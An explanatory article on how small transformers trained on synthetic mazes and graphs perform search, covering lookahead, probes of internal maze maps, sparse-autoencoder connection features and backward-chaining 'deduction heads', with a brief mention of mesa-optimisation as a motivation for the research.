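# Path-finding and graph search learned by transformers on synthetic tasks

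## Mazes, graphs and what a transformer must do to find a path

Path-finding and graph search are artificial tasks on which researchers train small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A program generates a maze, or some other network of points and links, and writes it out as a string of symbols together with a start and a goal. The model has to produce the route, or sometimes only its first step. Because the program also computes the right answer, researchers can make as many examples as they like and score every one. The model in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024), for example, has 1.2 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while a large language model has billions. Researchers can examine a network that small closely enough to see how it arrives at its answers.

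Researchers want to know whether a transformer can learn to search, how it does so if it can, and at what point the learning fails.

### Graphs, paths and search

A graph is a set of points (vertices) and links between pairs of them (edges). An edge may run both ways, like a corridor, or only one way, in which case the graph is directed. A maze is a graph whose vertices are cells and whose edges join neighbouring cells with no wall between them. If a maze has no loops, exactly one path joins any two cells, and the graph is a tree.

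A path is a sequence of vertices with an edge leading from each to the next. Its length is the number of edges, and the distance between two vertices is the length of the shortest path between them. *Lecture 9* of Demaine, Ku and Solomon's algorithms course at MIT lists the standard problems in order of difficulty. The easiest is connectivity, or reachability, which means deciding whether any path leads from one given vertex to another. The next is finding a shortest path between the two, followed by finding shortest paths from one vertex to all the others. A method that solves a harder problem on this list also solves the easier ones.

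The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two of its vertices, and it is usually defined as infinite if the graph is in several separate pieces. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts only pairs of vertices connected by a path, which keeps the diameter finite. The diameter is then the longest distance over which a model might have to confirm a connection.

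Two classic ways to explore a graph are breadth-first search and depth-first search. Breadth-first search visits every neighbour of the start, then every new neighbour of those, and so on. It therefore reaches each vertex by a shortest path from the start. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes, then backs up to the last junction with an untried exit and follows that.

*Basic Graph Algorithms* (Erickson, 2017) presents breadth-first and depth-first search as a single procedure. It keeps a store of vertices still to visit, and repeatedly takes one out, marks it as visited, and puts its neighbours in. Taking out the oldest entry first gives breadth-first search, and taking out the newest gives depth-first search. In both cases, the loop runs for as many rounds as the graph requires. A transformer has no such loop within a single prediction, which is much of why these tasks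 are interesting.

### Two chains

For example, a directed graph might have seventeen vertices, with two chains running out from the start, vertex 1. One chain goes through vertices 2 to 9 in order, and the other goes through vertices 10 to 17 in order. The goal is vertex 9.

Anyone who sees a drawing of this graph can tell that the first step is to vertex 2. A program that has only the edges must work this out, because vertices 2 and 10 each have one edge coming in and one going out. Their paths differ at the far end, so to choose 2 over 10 the program must link 2 to 9 across seven edges. Breadth-first search finds 2 and 10 in its first round, 3 and 11 in its second, and does not reach the goal until its eighth. Depth-first search may take the right branch first, or it may go all the way to 17 and have to come back.

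Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure this kind of difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps a model must search from the start before it can tell which first step is right. Let P be the path to the goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the other paths out of the start that share no further vertex with P. Then the lookahead is

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }

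The formula takes a minimum because a model can choose the right branch either by following it to the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end and eliminating it. In the two-chain graph, both branches are eight edges long, so the lookahead is 8. If the second chain stopped at vertex 12, three steps would be enough to rule it out, and the lookahead would be 3 even though the goal would be just as far away. Lookahead can therefore be much smaller than the distance to the goal, so a model that finds long paths has not necessarily had to look far ahead.

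(A graph made of equal chains running out from one centre is a star graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, made this shape a standard test of training methods.)

### From graph to text

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary language models a token is a word or a piece of one. In these tasks each vertex usually has a token of its own, and the graph becomes a list of its edges in random order, followed by the goal and the start, and then by the path. The two-chain graph might look like this:

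```
12→13  4→5  1→10  8→9  15→16  2→3  10→11  6→7
1→2  14→15  3→4  16→17  7→8  11→12  5→6  13→14
goal 9   start 1
path 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
```

The model receives everything up to the first vertex of the path and has to supply the rest, though the details differ between studies. Brinkmann's group used trees of sixteen vertices and gave the goal before the start, as above. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, wrote out mazes with one token per cell, such as (0,1), and gave the start first. Saparov and colleagues asked only for the next vertex. Ye and colleagues' models take, instead of text, a table of zeros and ones that marks which pairs of vertices share an edge, and predict for every pair at once whether a path connects them.

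Shuffling the edges matters because a model could otherwise copy the chain straight off the list without learning anything about graphs. Random labels matter for the same reason, and Bachmann and Nagarajan drew new ones for every graph. The two chains are numbered in order here only for readability. In the training data, vertex 2 could be labelled 64, and the label would give no hint of which chain the vertex belonged to.

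### What one forward pass can do

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in the model of Brinkmann and colleagues). The vectors then go through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. For the token at position i, layer ℓ computes

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention heads and m is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The running sum x is the residual stream of that position. Layers add to it and do not replace it, so a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote.

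Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so the model needs it to join one edge to the next. An attention head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content the head copies. For example, a head might copy the label 8 to the position of the 9 in "8→9", so that a single vector holds the whole edge.

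Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. If "8→9" comes before "7→8" in a shuffled list, as it does above, information about "7→8" cannot reach the position of "8→9", though tokens after the list can still draw on both. Saparov and colleagues removed the mask for this reason, and Ye and colleagues also work without one. Brinkmann and colleagues keep the mask, as do Ivanitskiy and colleagues.

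After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A run from input to one output token is called a forward pass, and it has the same number of layers however large the graph is. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search*, an Alignment Forum essay, that information in a transformer only moves upward from layer to layer, which caps the number of serial steps behind any single prediction. They also note that a layer cannot run again within the same pass. Each layer has its own weights, so if a search needs the same routine at three depths, training has to produce that routine three times.

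This matters even on a graph with seventeen vertices. Brinkmann's model and the first one that Saparov's group trained both have six layers. If a six-layer model advanced only one edge per layer, it would run out of layers before it linked vertex 2 to vertex 9. Unless it guesses, it must advance more than one edge in some layers.

A model can get around the cap by writing intermediate steps as tokens before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes adds another forward pass. Search within a single forward pass, without written steps, is called latent search.

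### Why the first step is the hard one

These models are usually trained by next-token prediction on complete examples. The model learns to assign a high probability to each token of the path, given all the correct tokens before it. It has to continue from its own output only after training.

In the two-chain graph, the model can predict 4 after 1, 2, 3 by finding the one edge in the list that begins with 3 and reading off its other end. It doesn't need to use the goal. The same is true for every vertex from 3 to 9, which makes seven of the eight predictions after the start. Only the choice of 2 over 10 requires search, because two edges begin with 1 and neither contains the goal.

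Average accuracy can therefore mislead. A model that had learned to follow edges but chose randomly between the two branches at the fork would get about 94% of those eight tokens right when given the correct preceding tokens. It would still produce the wrong path half the time, going to 10 and then following the edges to 17.

In mazes, the difficulty is less concentrated in the first choice of direction, because there may be more forks further along, but that choice is still harder to predict than the path as a whole. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested their larger model on six-by-six mazes without loops. It correctly predicted a randomly chosen token of the path 98.0% of the time and the first real choice of direction 86.7% of the time. Their smaller model, which had trained only on mazes with no forks, scored 90.2% and 67.2%.

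Writing the path one vertex at a time does not help the model at the fork, even though it may resemble chain of thought, because the model must output the first vertex before any of the steps that would justify it. Brinkmann and colleagues stress that the model has to fit several steps of reasoning into the single forward pass that produces that vertex.

### Telling search from a good guess

A correct first step is not enough to tell how the model found it. The model may have traced the chain from end to end, or it may have learned a shortcut based on some regularity in how the program generates graphs. Such a shortcut works on most examples and fails on the rest.

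Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, had their own reason to care about the difference. The influential paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* had defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. If training produces such a network, its objective may not be the one it was trained for, a worry known as mesa-optimisation. But NicholasKees and janus thought the field had very little idea what learned search would look like inside a transformer. They suggested training transformers on "searchy" data, such as mazes or chess games, and looking inside them.

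Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, chose mazes because people understand them and the algorithms that solve them very well, so search, if present, should be easier to identify in a small maze-solver than in a pretrained language model. In a proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the same group, UnSearch, adds that it believes solving mazes robustly requires some kind of internal search. In the 2023 post, however, they found it "fairly plausible" that their models would learn no systematic search at all, and they warned that a sophisticated search can be hard to distinguish from crude heuristics that happen to be good enough. Other groups studied the same tasks with less interest in mesa-optimisation. Saparov and colleagues wanted to know whether language models search badly because they lack data,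 because they are too small, or because of the architecture itself.

Answering these questions requires looking inside the network, and the studies share a small set of tools for this. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one fact from a model's internal vectors, such as whether 9 is reachable from 2. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. NicholasKees and janus warned that probes usually find correlation rather than causation.

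Activation patching is a causal intervention in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on the output. For example, they might run the model on the two-chain graph once with goal 9 and once with goal 17, then copy one internal vector from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes from 10 to 2, the choice depends on something in that vector.

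Causal scrubbing tests a more specific claim about what a component's output represents. Researchers replace the output with the same component's output on a different graph, chosen so that the two outputs should be interchangeable if the claim is right. They then measure how much of its performance the model keeps, on a scale where 100% means performance is unchanged and 0% means the model does no better than a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

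A probe can find only the features that researchers choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that instead learns features without labels. It represents each internal vector using a few active features from a large set, and researchers then work out what those features correspond to. Spies and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, used a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features in maze-solving models, then altered those features and checked whether the route changed.

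## How a maze is stored inside a transformer that solves it

A maze-solving transformer receives the maze as a shuffled list of connections between neighbouring cells. If a pair of neighbouring cells is not in the list, there is a wall between them. To find a route, the model has to combine entries that may be a hundred tokens apart. It could look up the current cell in the list at every step, or it could first build an internal map of the maze and choose its steps from that. Two studies by overlapping teams, in 2023 and 2024, looked for such a map inside the network.

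### The mazes and the first two models

Both teams made their mazes with maze-dataset, an open-source library presented in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) and later in a journal paper, *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025). The library lets researchers change one property of the mazes at a time and see how this affects a trained model's performance. It starts from a grid with every wall in place. A randomised depth-first search then opens walls until all the cells form one tree. One setting forbids forks, which leaves only corridors. Another, percolation, opens extra connections at random, which can create loops. The library draws a start and a goal at random and finds the shortest path between them with A*, a standard search algorithm.

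Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained many transformers on such mazes and examined two of them closely. The smaller has about 1.2 million parameters and six layers, and it trained on three million mazes without forks. The larger has about 9.6 million parameters and twelve layers, and it trained on five million mazes of various sizes with many forks. The researchers picked it because it solved complex mazes better than any of their other models. They then tested both on 256 unseen mazes of each kind:

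| Model and test mazes | Path exactly right | No wall crossed | Target reached | First choice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, 6×6 branching | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| Larger, 6×6 with some loops | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| Larger, 7×7 branching | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% | 60.2% |
| Smaller, 6×6 without forks | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Smaller, 6×6 branching | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 67.2% |

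(For mazes with loops, the figure for exactly right paths is a lower bound, because a different path of the same length counts as wrong.)

Reaching the target is weak evidence that a model represents the maze, because the target cell is in the prompt and a model can end its path there without any information about the walls. On six-by-six branching mazes, the larger model reached the target 99.2% of the time but avoided walls only 84.0% of the time, so at least 15% of its paths reached the target through a wall. The dense part of its training mazes never exceeded six by six cells. On seven-by-seven mazes, it still nearly always reached the target, but at least 68% of its paths got there through a wall.

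The first step is again where mistakes are most common. On six-by-six branching mazes, the larger model got 13.3% of first choices and 17.6% of whole paths wrong, so about three in four of its failures seem to begin with the first step.

### Reading every wall from one vector

The prompt ends with a marker that opens the path. Because of the causal mask, this is the only position in the prompt that can use information from all the others, so it is a natural place to look for a map of the maze. Ivanitskiy's team trained linear probes on the residual stream there, with four probes for each cell, one per side. Each probe takes the dot product of the residual stream vector with its own direction and predicts a wall if the result is above 0.5. A six-by-six maze needs 144 probes per layer, all applied to the same vector.

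In the larger model, the probes could reconstruct almost the whole maze. They worked best at the second layer, where they were right more than 90% of the time. Some of this is easy because the outer walls are always there, but in a six-by-six maze without loops, guessing a wall on every outer side and an opening everywhere else would be right for only about 94 of the 144 sides, or 65%. Within two layers, attention had therefore carried information about the whole list into a single vector of 256 numbers.

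The smaller model, which was trained only on corridors, showed no clear sign of such a map. Among all the transformers trained for the study, some solved mazes well even though probes could not recover the walls, but the very best models also had a readable map. A transformer can apparently solve mazes fairly well without such a map, or with one in a form that linear probes miss.

The researchers also applied probes to copies of both models saved during training. In the larger model, the probes improved fastest when the model was improving fastest at solving mazes. These sudden gains resemble grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. The team called this overlap "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the model uses the map. That seems right, since some other change in the network could have caused both improvements.

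Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think the pond represents it. Attempts to change the model's behaviour by editing the vector along the probes' directions did not work well.

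### Neighbouring cells and adjacency heads

Some spatial structure is present even before the first layer, in the embeddings (the vectors that the model first assigns to each token). Before training, nothing marks the token (1,2) as closer to (1,3) than to (5,0), but after training, cells near each other on the grid tend to have embeddings that are close together. This is presumably because only neighbouring cells share a connection, since the order of the list is random and cannot explain it. An embedding is the same in every maze, so it can reflect only the grid that all mazes share, and the model has to get the walls of a particular maze from the prompt.

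To find the parts of the smaller model that deal with walls, Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured how far each attention head pushed the output towards the correct next cell. When the model is partway along a path, one head in the last layer, which they named an adjacency head, attends overwhelmingly to cells one open step from the current cell. A little of its attention goes to cells three, five or more steps away, always an odd number. Each step on a grid changes the colour of the square, as on a chessboard, so two cells that touch across a wall are always an odd number of steps apart. The stray attention is therefore going to neighbours across a wall, which may be connected with the model's tendency to pass through walls.

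The larger model gave a related result. The team translated the vector at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. After the second layer, neighbours with an open connection gained probability relative to neighbours behind walls. The probes also recovered the map best at this point.

These findings do not yet establish a mechanism. The adjacency head was found in the smaller model, but only the larger model has a readable map. An adjacency head might not need a map, since it could find the current cell in the list and copy the cell on the other side of the arrow. The researchers did not test whether switching heads off made the paths worse, and left such tests to future work.

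### One semicolon per connection

The follow-up by Spies and colleagues, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, analyzes its models from the first layer forward. Its mazes have no loops, and each connection in the prompt takes four tokens: a cell, an arrow, another cell and a semicolon. The team trained a range of new models and chose two that represent token order differently. One learned a vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the embedding of the token there (learned positions). The other rotates its query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are (rotary positions). Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. The learned-position model solved 96.6% of the mazes, and the rotary model 94.3%.

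In both models, some first-layer heads attend from each semicolon to the token one or three places back, where the two cells of the connection that just ended are stored. In "(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;", for example, the vector at the semicolon picks up both (1,2) and (1,3), so one position holds the entire connection. Three of the eight first-layer heads do this in the learned-position model, and all four do in the rotary model.

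If the maze's cells are coloured like a chessboard, one of the learned-position model's three heads attends mainly to the dark cells and the other two mainly to the light ones. Every connection joins a dark cell to a light one, so together the heads collect both ends. Spies and colleagues traced this pattern to the heads' weights. A head's query at a semicolon matches the keys of cells of one colour, and the position vectors favour the slots one and three places back. Past the hundredth token, however, the heads start to attend five and seven places back instead, to the cells of the previous connection. In the rotary model, the heads divide the cells in a more complicated way.

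### Features for single connections

Attention patterns show where a head gets its information, but later layers receive only the resulting vector. The team therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream just after the first layer. As a check, they replaced the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the models behaved as before, so the reconstruction had kept the information the models use from the first layer.

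Working out which features stood for which connections was harder. The researchers first compared mazes with and without a particular connection, but this worked only some of the time, because opening a wall can change the solution and therefore the features related to the route. So they trained a decision tree for each connection, a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the feature values. Each tree used the features at a single semicolon to classify 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. The features a tree tested were the ones that stood for its connection.

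The rotary model used a single feature for each connection. The learned-position model used two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. A second autoencoder on the same model found the same two-part code. Spies and colleagues suspect that this model has not fully separated its map from its information about token positions. This would also help explain why the earlier probe experiments failed in models with learned positions. The direction a probe finds may mix the specific feature with the shared one, so that pushing the vector along it disturbs both.

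The team had identified the heads and the features separately, so they checked whether the two matched. For each head, they replaced its output at the semicolon with its average output in mazes that lacked the connection, then measured how much the connection's feature changed. In the learned-position model, each head mainly affected the features for cells of its own colour, as expected from the attention patterns. In the rotary model, the effects were clear but followed no tidy pattern.

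### Opening a wall from inside

Because each connection had its own feature, the researchers could edit the map without changing the prompt. To open a wall, they set the connection's feature to its highest value in a small sample of mazes. To close a connection, they set its feature to zero. The remaining five layers then ran on the edited vectors, and the model wrote out a path. An edit succeeded if the path was correct for the altered maze. The team tried each edit on 200 examples and counted only those the model had solved before the edit.

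In one case, switching on the rotary model's feature for a connection between (1,2) and (1,3), two cells with a wall between them, made the model change its route as if the wall were gone. Later layers must therefore use the feature to compute the path.

Adding connections worked more often than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on its absence, which would fit a prompt that lists openings and never mentions walls. But adding was also the stronger edit. A connection that is not in the prompt has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers switched its feature on at every semicolon in the list. Removing a connection changes little except at one semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. After a removal, both cells also remain in the prompt, where a later layer could read them again. The experiments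 do not separate these explanations.

The evidence for the asymmetry also comes only from the rotary model. Every removal failed in the learned-position model, but for a reason unrelated to its map. A removal test starts from a prompt that includes the extra connection, which makes the list longer than any in training. The learned-position model has no properly trained vectors for the additional positions, so it could not solve these mazes even before the removal.

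Adding a connection internally avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same length. The researchers did this by switching on the specific feature at semicolons that belonged to other connections, where the general feature was already present. The learned-position model took account of the extra connection in 35% of cases. So the later layers can sometimes use more connections than any training maze contained, and at least part of the failure on long prompts comes from the position vectors rather than the size of the maze.

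### Whether the map is a world model

Spies and colleagues use Millière and Buckner's definition of world models as "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations" of the domain that a model's input describes. The connection features fit this definition fairly well. They preserve structure in the sense that each possible connection has its own feature or pair of features. They are causally efficacious because switching them on redirects the path, though the evidence that switching them off does so is weaker.

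Millière and Buckner also list what mainstream philosophical theories require of an internal pattern that represents something: it must carry information about that thing, affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. The edit that opens a wall bears on all three requirements. The feature normally tracks a real connection, and when the researchers switch it on for a connection that doesn't exist, the model plans a route that the maze does not allow.

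*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a stricter test, under which a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. If one could, the structure is attributed to the data rather than the network. This matters for mazes because the prompt already lists every connection. The semicolon features are a borderline case at best, since each condenses four adjacent tokens into one vector, and a linear classifier on those four tokens could detect the connection just as well. The single vector that Ivanitskiy's team probed is more likely to pass, since the model had to gather its contents from all over the list, but it lacks the causal evidence available for the semicolon features. Neither study has therefore shown a maze map that the model clearly learned and also clearly uses.

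The claim that a transformer has learned a map is easier to defend when the prompt doesn't contain one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a 48-layer transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Its input gives the origin, the destination and the turns so far, but never the street plan. An earlier group had reconstructed a map from the model's routes, found many impossible streets in it, and concluded that the model was far from having learned the city's layout. Beckmann's team examined the model's internal vectors and found a good map. For 99.6% of the 4,516 intersections, they could tell from the vectors whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They could also change the position encoded in the vectors to an intersection next to the goal, and the model's next move would then head for the goal from there. This worked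 in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

The impossible streets came from errors in tracking position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the residual stream, so their features overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, as it tends to be late in a long ride with the goal still far off, the feature for another intersection can be stronger, and the model may make a turn that is legal only there. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the problem. A model can therefore have an accurate map and still produce bad routes. A similar error may explain the paths through walls in the 2023 maze study, though nobody in that study tested this.

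The methods that worked for Spies and colleagues do not work on every maze-solver. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a 27-million-parameter network that solves 30-by-30 mazes by passing its internal vectors through the same layers many times. Probes could detect walls and tell with about 96% accuracy whether the model's path validly joined the start to the goal. Yet erasing the directions that the probes used did no more damage than erasing random ones. Removing the 50 most active sparse autoencoder features lowered the share of valid paths by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features.

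This does not contradict the 2024 result. Rodrigues and Kang ranked features by how active they were, while Spies and colleagues looked for the feature for a particular connection. Rodrigues and Kang's network is also very different, and it takes in the maze as a grid rather than a list with semicolons. It remains unclear whether clearly identifiable connection features are common in maze-solvers or depend on the format of the prompt.

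### From map to route

The connection features appear after the first of six layers. The other five select the route, but Spies and colleagues do not explain how. Their edits cannot show which method the model uses, because any sensible method would respond to a newly opened wall. The model would take the shortcut whether it traced back from the goal, spread out from the start, or joined short stretches of path into longer ones.

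The taxi model shows that a map and the means of using it can be separate parts of a network. Besides the map, Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a set of directions in the residual stream that encodes the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. The map makes the model more likely to choose legal turns, and the compass makes it more likely to turn towards the goal. When the researchers removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

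A model may also do part of its route-finding before anyone asks it for a route. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, gave a three-layer transformer a record of exploration in an unfamiliar environment and asked for the best move from a given place. As the record grew longer, the model's internal vectors came to mirror the layout of the environment. But the model still chose correctly when the researchers prevented the final position from attending to the places between the current location and the goal, so it was not tracing the route at the moment of decision. In five-by-five grids, it appeared to compute the straight-line direction to the goal and move that way. In branching mazes, it appeared to mark the steps on the path from the entrance to the goal while processing the record, then only check for a mark at its current location when choosing a move.

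An explanation of how a transformer solves a maze would need to trace the computation from the map to the chosen step. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) does this for one kind of move in Sudoku. Its eight-layer model represents the board by rows, columns and boxes, the units to which the rules apply. In the last layer, individual neurons detect when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell and raise that digit's probability.

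That is an easier target than a route, because the decision depends only on a single cell and the digits already excluded from it, while a first step in a maze can depend on a fork twenty cells away. Newer maze studies have mostly asked other questions. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, Potapov (2026) built a two-dimensional memory into a transformer and found that it predicted the results of moves better than a standard transformer, but he did not examine how either model worked internally. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) studies large pretrained models. The closest thing to a complete account of route-finding comes from a simpler setting, the sixteen-vertex trees of Brinkmann and colleagues, where the model works backwards from the goal.

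## Tracing back from the goal, one edge per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues used trees in which every edge leads from a parent to a child and no vertex has more than two children. The root is the only vertex without a parent, and a leaf is a vertex without children. The model has to write out the path from the root to a goal leaf, which the program picks at random.

The team trained its six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, on 150,000 of these trees and tested it on 15,000 new ones. The model wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of the new trees. More than 10¹⁹ labelled trees of this size exist, so it could not have memorised the answers. It mainly uses backward chaining, which means starting at the goal and stepping back along the edges towards the root.

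### Joining the two ends of each edge

Each vertex has two tokens, one for edges that start there and one for edges that end there. The edge "8→9" is a source token, 8, followed by a target token, →9. For every edge, the first layer's head copies the source label to the target token.

Linear probes confirm this. A probe at the target token identified the edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrong edges.) At the source token, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the causal mask prevents that position from using the target token that follows it.

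The same head also copies the goal to the last position, where the model has to produce the next vertex. A probe for the goal at that position scored 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. The head can do both because its attention depends on position. From a target token it attends to the token just before, and from any position after the goal it attends to the goal, which is always in the same place.

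### Deduction heads

After the first layer, the last position holds the goal, and each target token holds an edge. The second layer's head uses the goal as its query, which best matches the target token of the edge leading into the goal. The head copies the source stored there, so the last position now also holds the goal's parent. The next layer does the same with the parent, and so on.

Brinkmann's group calls these deduction heads. They are the reverse of induction heads, which are common in pretrained language models. When a token repeats, an induction head copies the token that came after the earlier occurrence, while a deduction head copies the one that came before it.

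In the two-chain graph, with goal 9, the six layers would proceed as follows:

| Layer | Edge matched | Vertex copied to the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 (the goal) |
| 2 | 8→9 | 8 |
| 3 | 7→8 | 7 |
| 4 | 6→7 | 6 |
| 5 | 5→6 | 5 |
| 6 | 4→5 | 4 |

The first layer joins the edges and copies the goal, so a model with L layers can take at most L−1 steps back. A six-layer model can take five steps back from the goal, vertex 9, which brings it to vertex 4, two steps short of vertex 2. Each vertex the model writes is closer to the goal, so the gap shrinks. Once the path reaches vertex 4, the model can trace all the remaining edges.

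Causal scrubbing gives the best evidence for this account. If the third layer's head writes the vertex two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same vertex in that position. The researchers swapped outputs between such trees for every layer. On paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, swaps in the first four layers still did little harm, but swaps in the last two made the model confidently predict wrong vertices, so the heads in those two layers must do something else when the path is long.

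For the second layer, the matching rule was also visible in the head's weights. Later heads also use the output of the feed-forward networks, which made their weights too hard to interpret this way.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models that answer questions by chaining several facts. Intervening on the first entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, while intervening on the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers. These models seem to look up the facts in the chain layer by layer.

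### Tracing several segments at once

A transformer applies the same heads at every position, so once it has learned deduction heads, it can trace back from several vertices in parallel. Brinkmann's model does this at tokens that have no other use, called register tokens because they serve as working memory. Some are punctuation marks, and others are source tokens whose labels the first layer has already copied elsewhere.

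In the first layer, each register token copies the label of some vertex in the tree, then traces back from that vertex in the next layers. In the last two or three layers, the last position attends to the register tokens and copies any segment that connects to its own. In the two-chain graph, the last position would trace back from 9 to 6 by the fourth layer. By then, a register token that began at 6 would have reached 3, and one that began at 3 would have reached 1. Copying both segments in the last two layers would connect the goal to vertex 2.

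The right segments may not be available. The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents the goal from influencing where they begin. The token at each position tends to begin at a particular label. For example, the token at position 36 usually begins at vertex 6, unless 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Since the program assigns labels at random, these starting points are effectively random places in the tree.

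To test whether register tokens hold path segments, the researchers first used the attention patterns to work out which segment each one should contain. A probe on the vectors after the fourth layer recovered those segments with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers then replaced the vectors at these positions with vectors from another tree, in ten runs of 1,000 examples each. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a large effect on longer paths. The model therefore uses the segments where backward chaining from the goal falls short, though other components also contributed to its predictions on long paths.

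The details vary with the order of the edge list. The model trained on shuffled lists, but the published analysis covers only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, a summary of the study, adds that when the list begins at the root, the model traces back from all fifteen target tokens. In that order, all the edges above a vertex come before it, so the mask does not block attention to them.

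Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that two large language models also store intermediate results at meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, and that the models' answers depend on these results.

### A rule of thumb about leaves

When neither method finds the whole path, the last two heads still help the model avoid illegal moves and dead ends. They attend to the target token of every edge except those that leave the current vertex. For each of these edges, they lower the score of the vertex it enters and raise the score of the vertex it leaves. The scores of vertices already on the path also fall.

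The heads skip the edges 1→2 and 1→10 at the start of the two-chain graph, so nothing lowers the scores of vertices 2 and 10, and their outgoing edges raise them. For vertices in the middle of a chain, one edge lowers the score and another raises it, so their scores stay about the same. The scores of the leaves, 9 and 17, only fall. Vertices 2 and 10 therefore tie for the highest score, so the model would make a legal move but would have to guess between the branches. If vertex 10 were a leaf, it would have no outgoing edge to raise its score, and 2 would score higher.

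This rule works better on the training trees than the tie suggests. A path of eleven edges uses twelve of the sixteen vertices, which leaves four for the side branches. Most wrong turns on a long path are therefore short, and many end immediately. A choice requires a lookahead of six or more only if both branches are at least six edges long, which takes at least twelve vertices below the fork. Such trees must be rare in a random sample, so the 99.7% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model handles them.

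Brinkmann and colleagues report that probes for the current vertex's children and for whether those children are leaves both scored zero after the fourth layer, about 0.48 and 0.50 after the fifth, and 0.98 and 0.96 after the sixth. The information appears in the layers where the two heads operate. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the evidence for backward chaining, because it consists of probes and an analysis of the heads' weights, with no experiment that switches the rule off.

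### Can training find this method?

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, can find backward chaining under simplified conditions. Their transformer has only one layer and uses chain of thought instead of more layers. The proof helps explain why training would produce backward chaining, which observing the method in one trained network does not.

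In the easier of their two tasks, the model writes the path from the goal back to the root. Each edge enters as a single vector that already contains its parent and child, so the model does not have to learn the joining step that takes up the first layer in Brinkmann's network. If x is the vector of the current vertex and yⱼ is the vector of the child in edge j, the attention on that edge is proportional to

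exp(yⱼᵀ B x)

where B is a matrix that training adjusts. The solution that Yang and colleagues construct makes yⱼᵀ B x equal to a large number α when the two vertices are the same, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the attention then goes to the edge that leads into the current vertex. In the two-chain graph, α = 10 would already put about 99.9% of it there. The model outputs that edge, its parent becomes the current vertex, and the next forward pass repeats the lookup.

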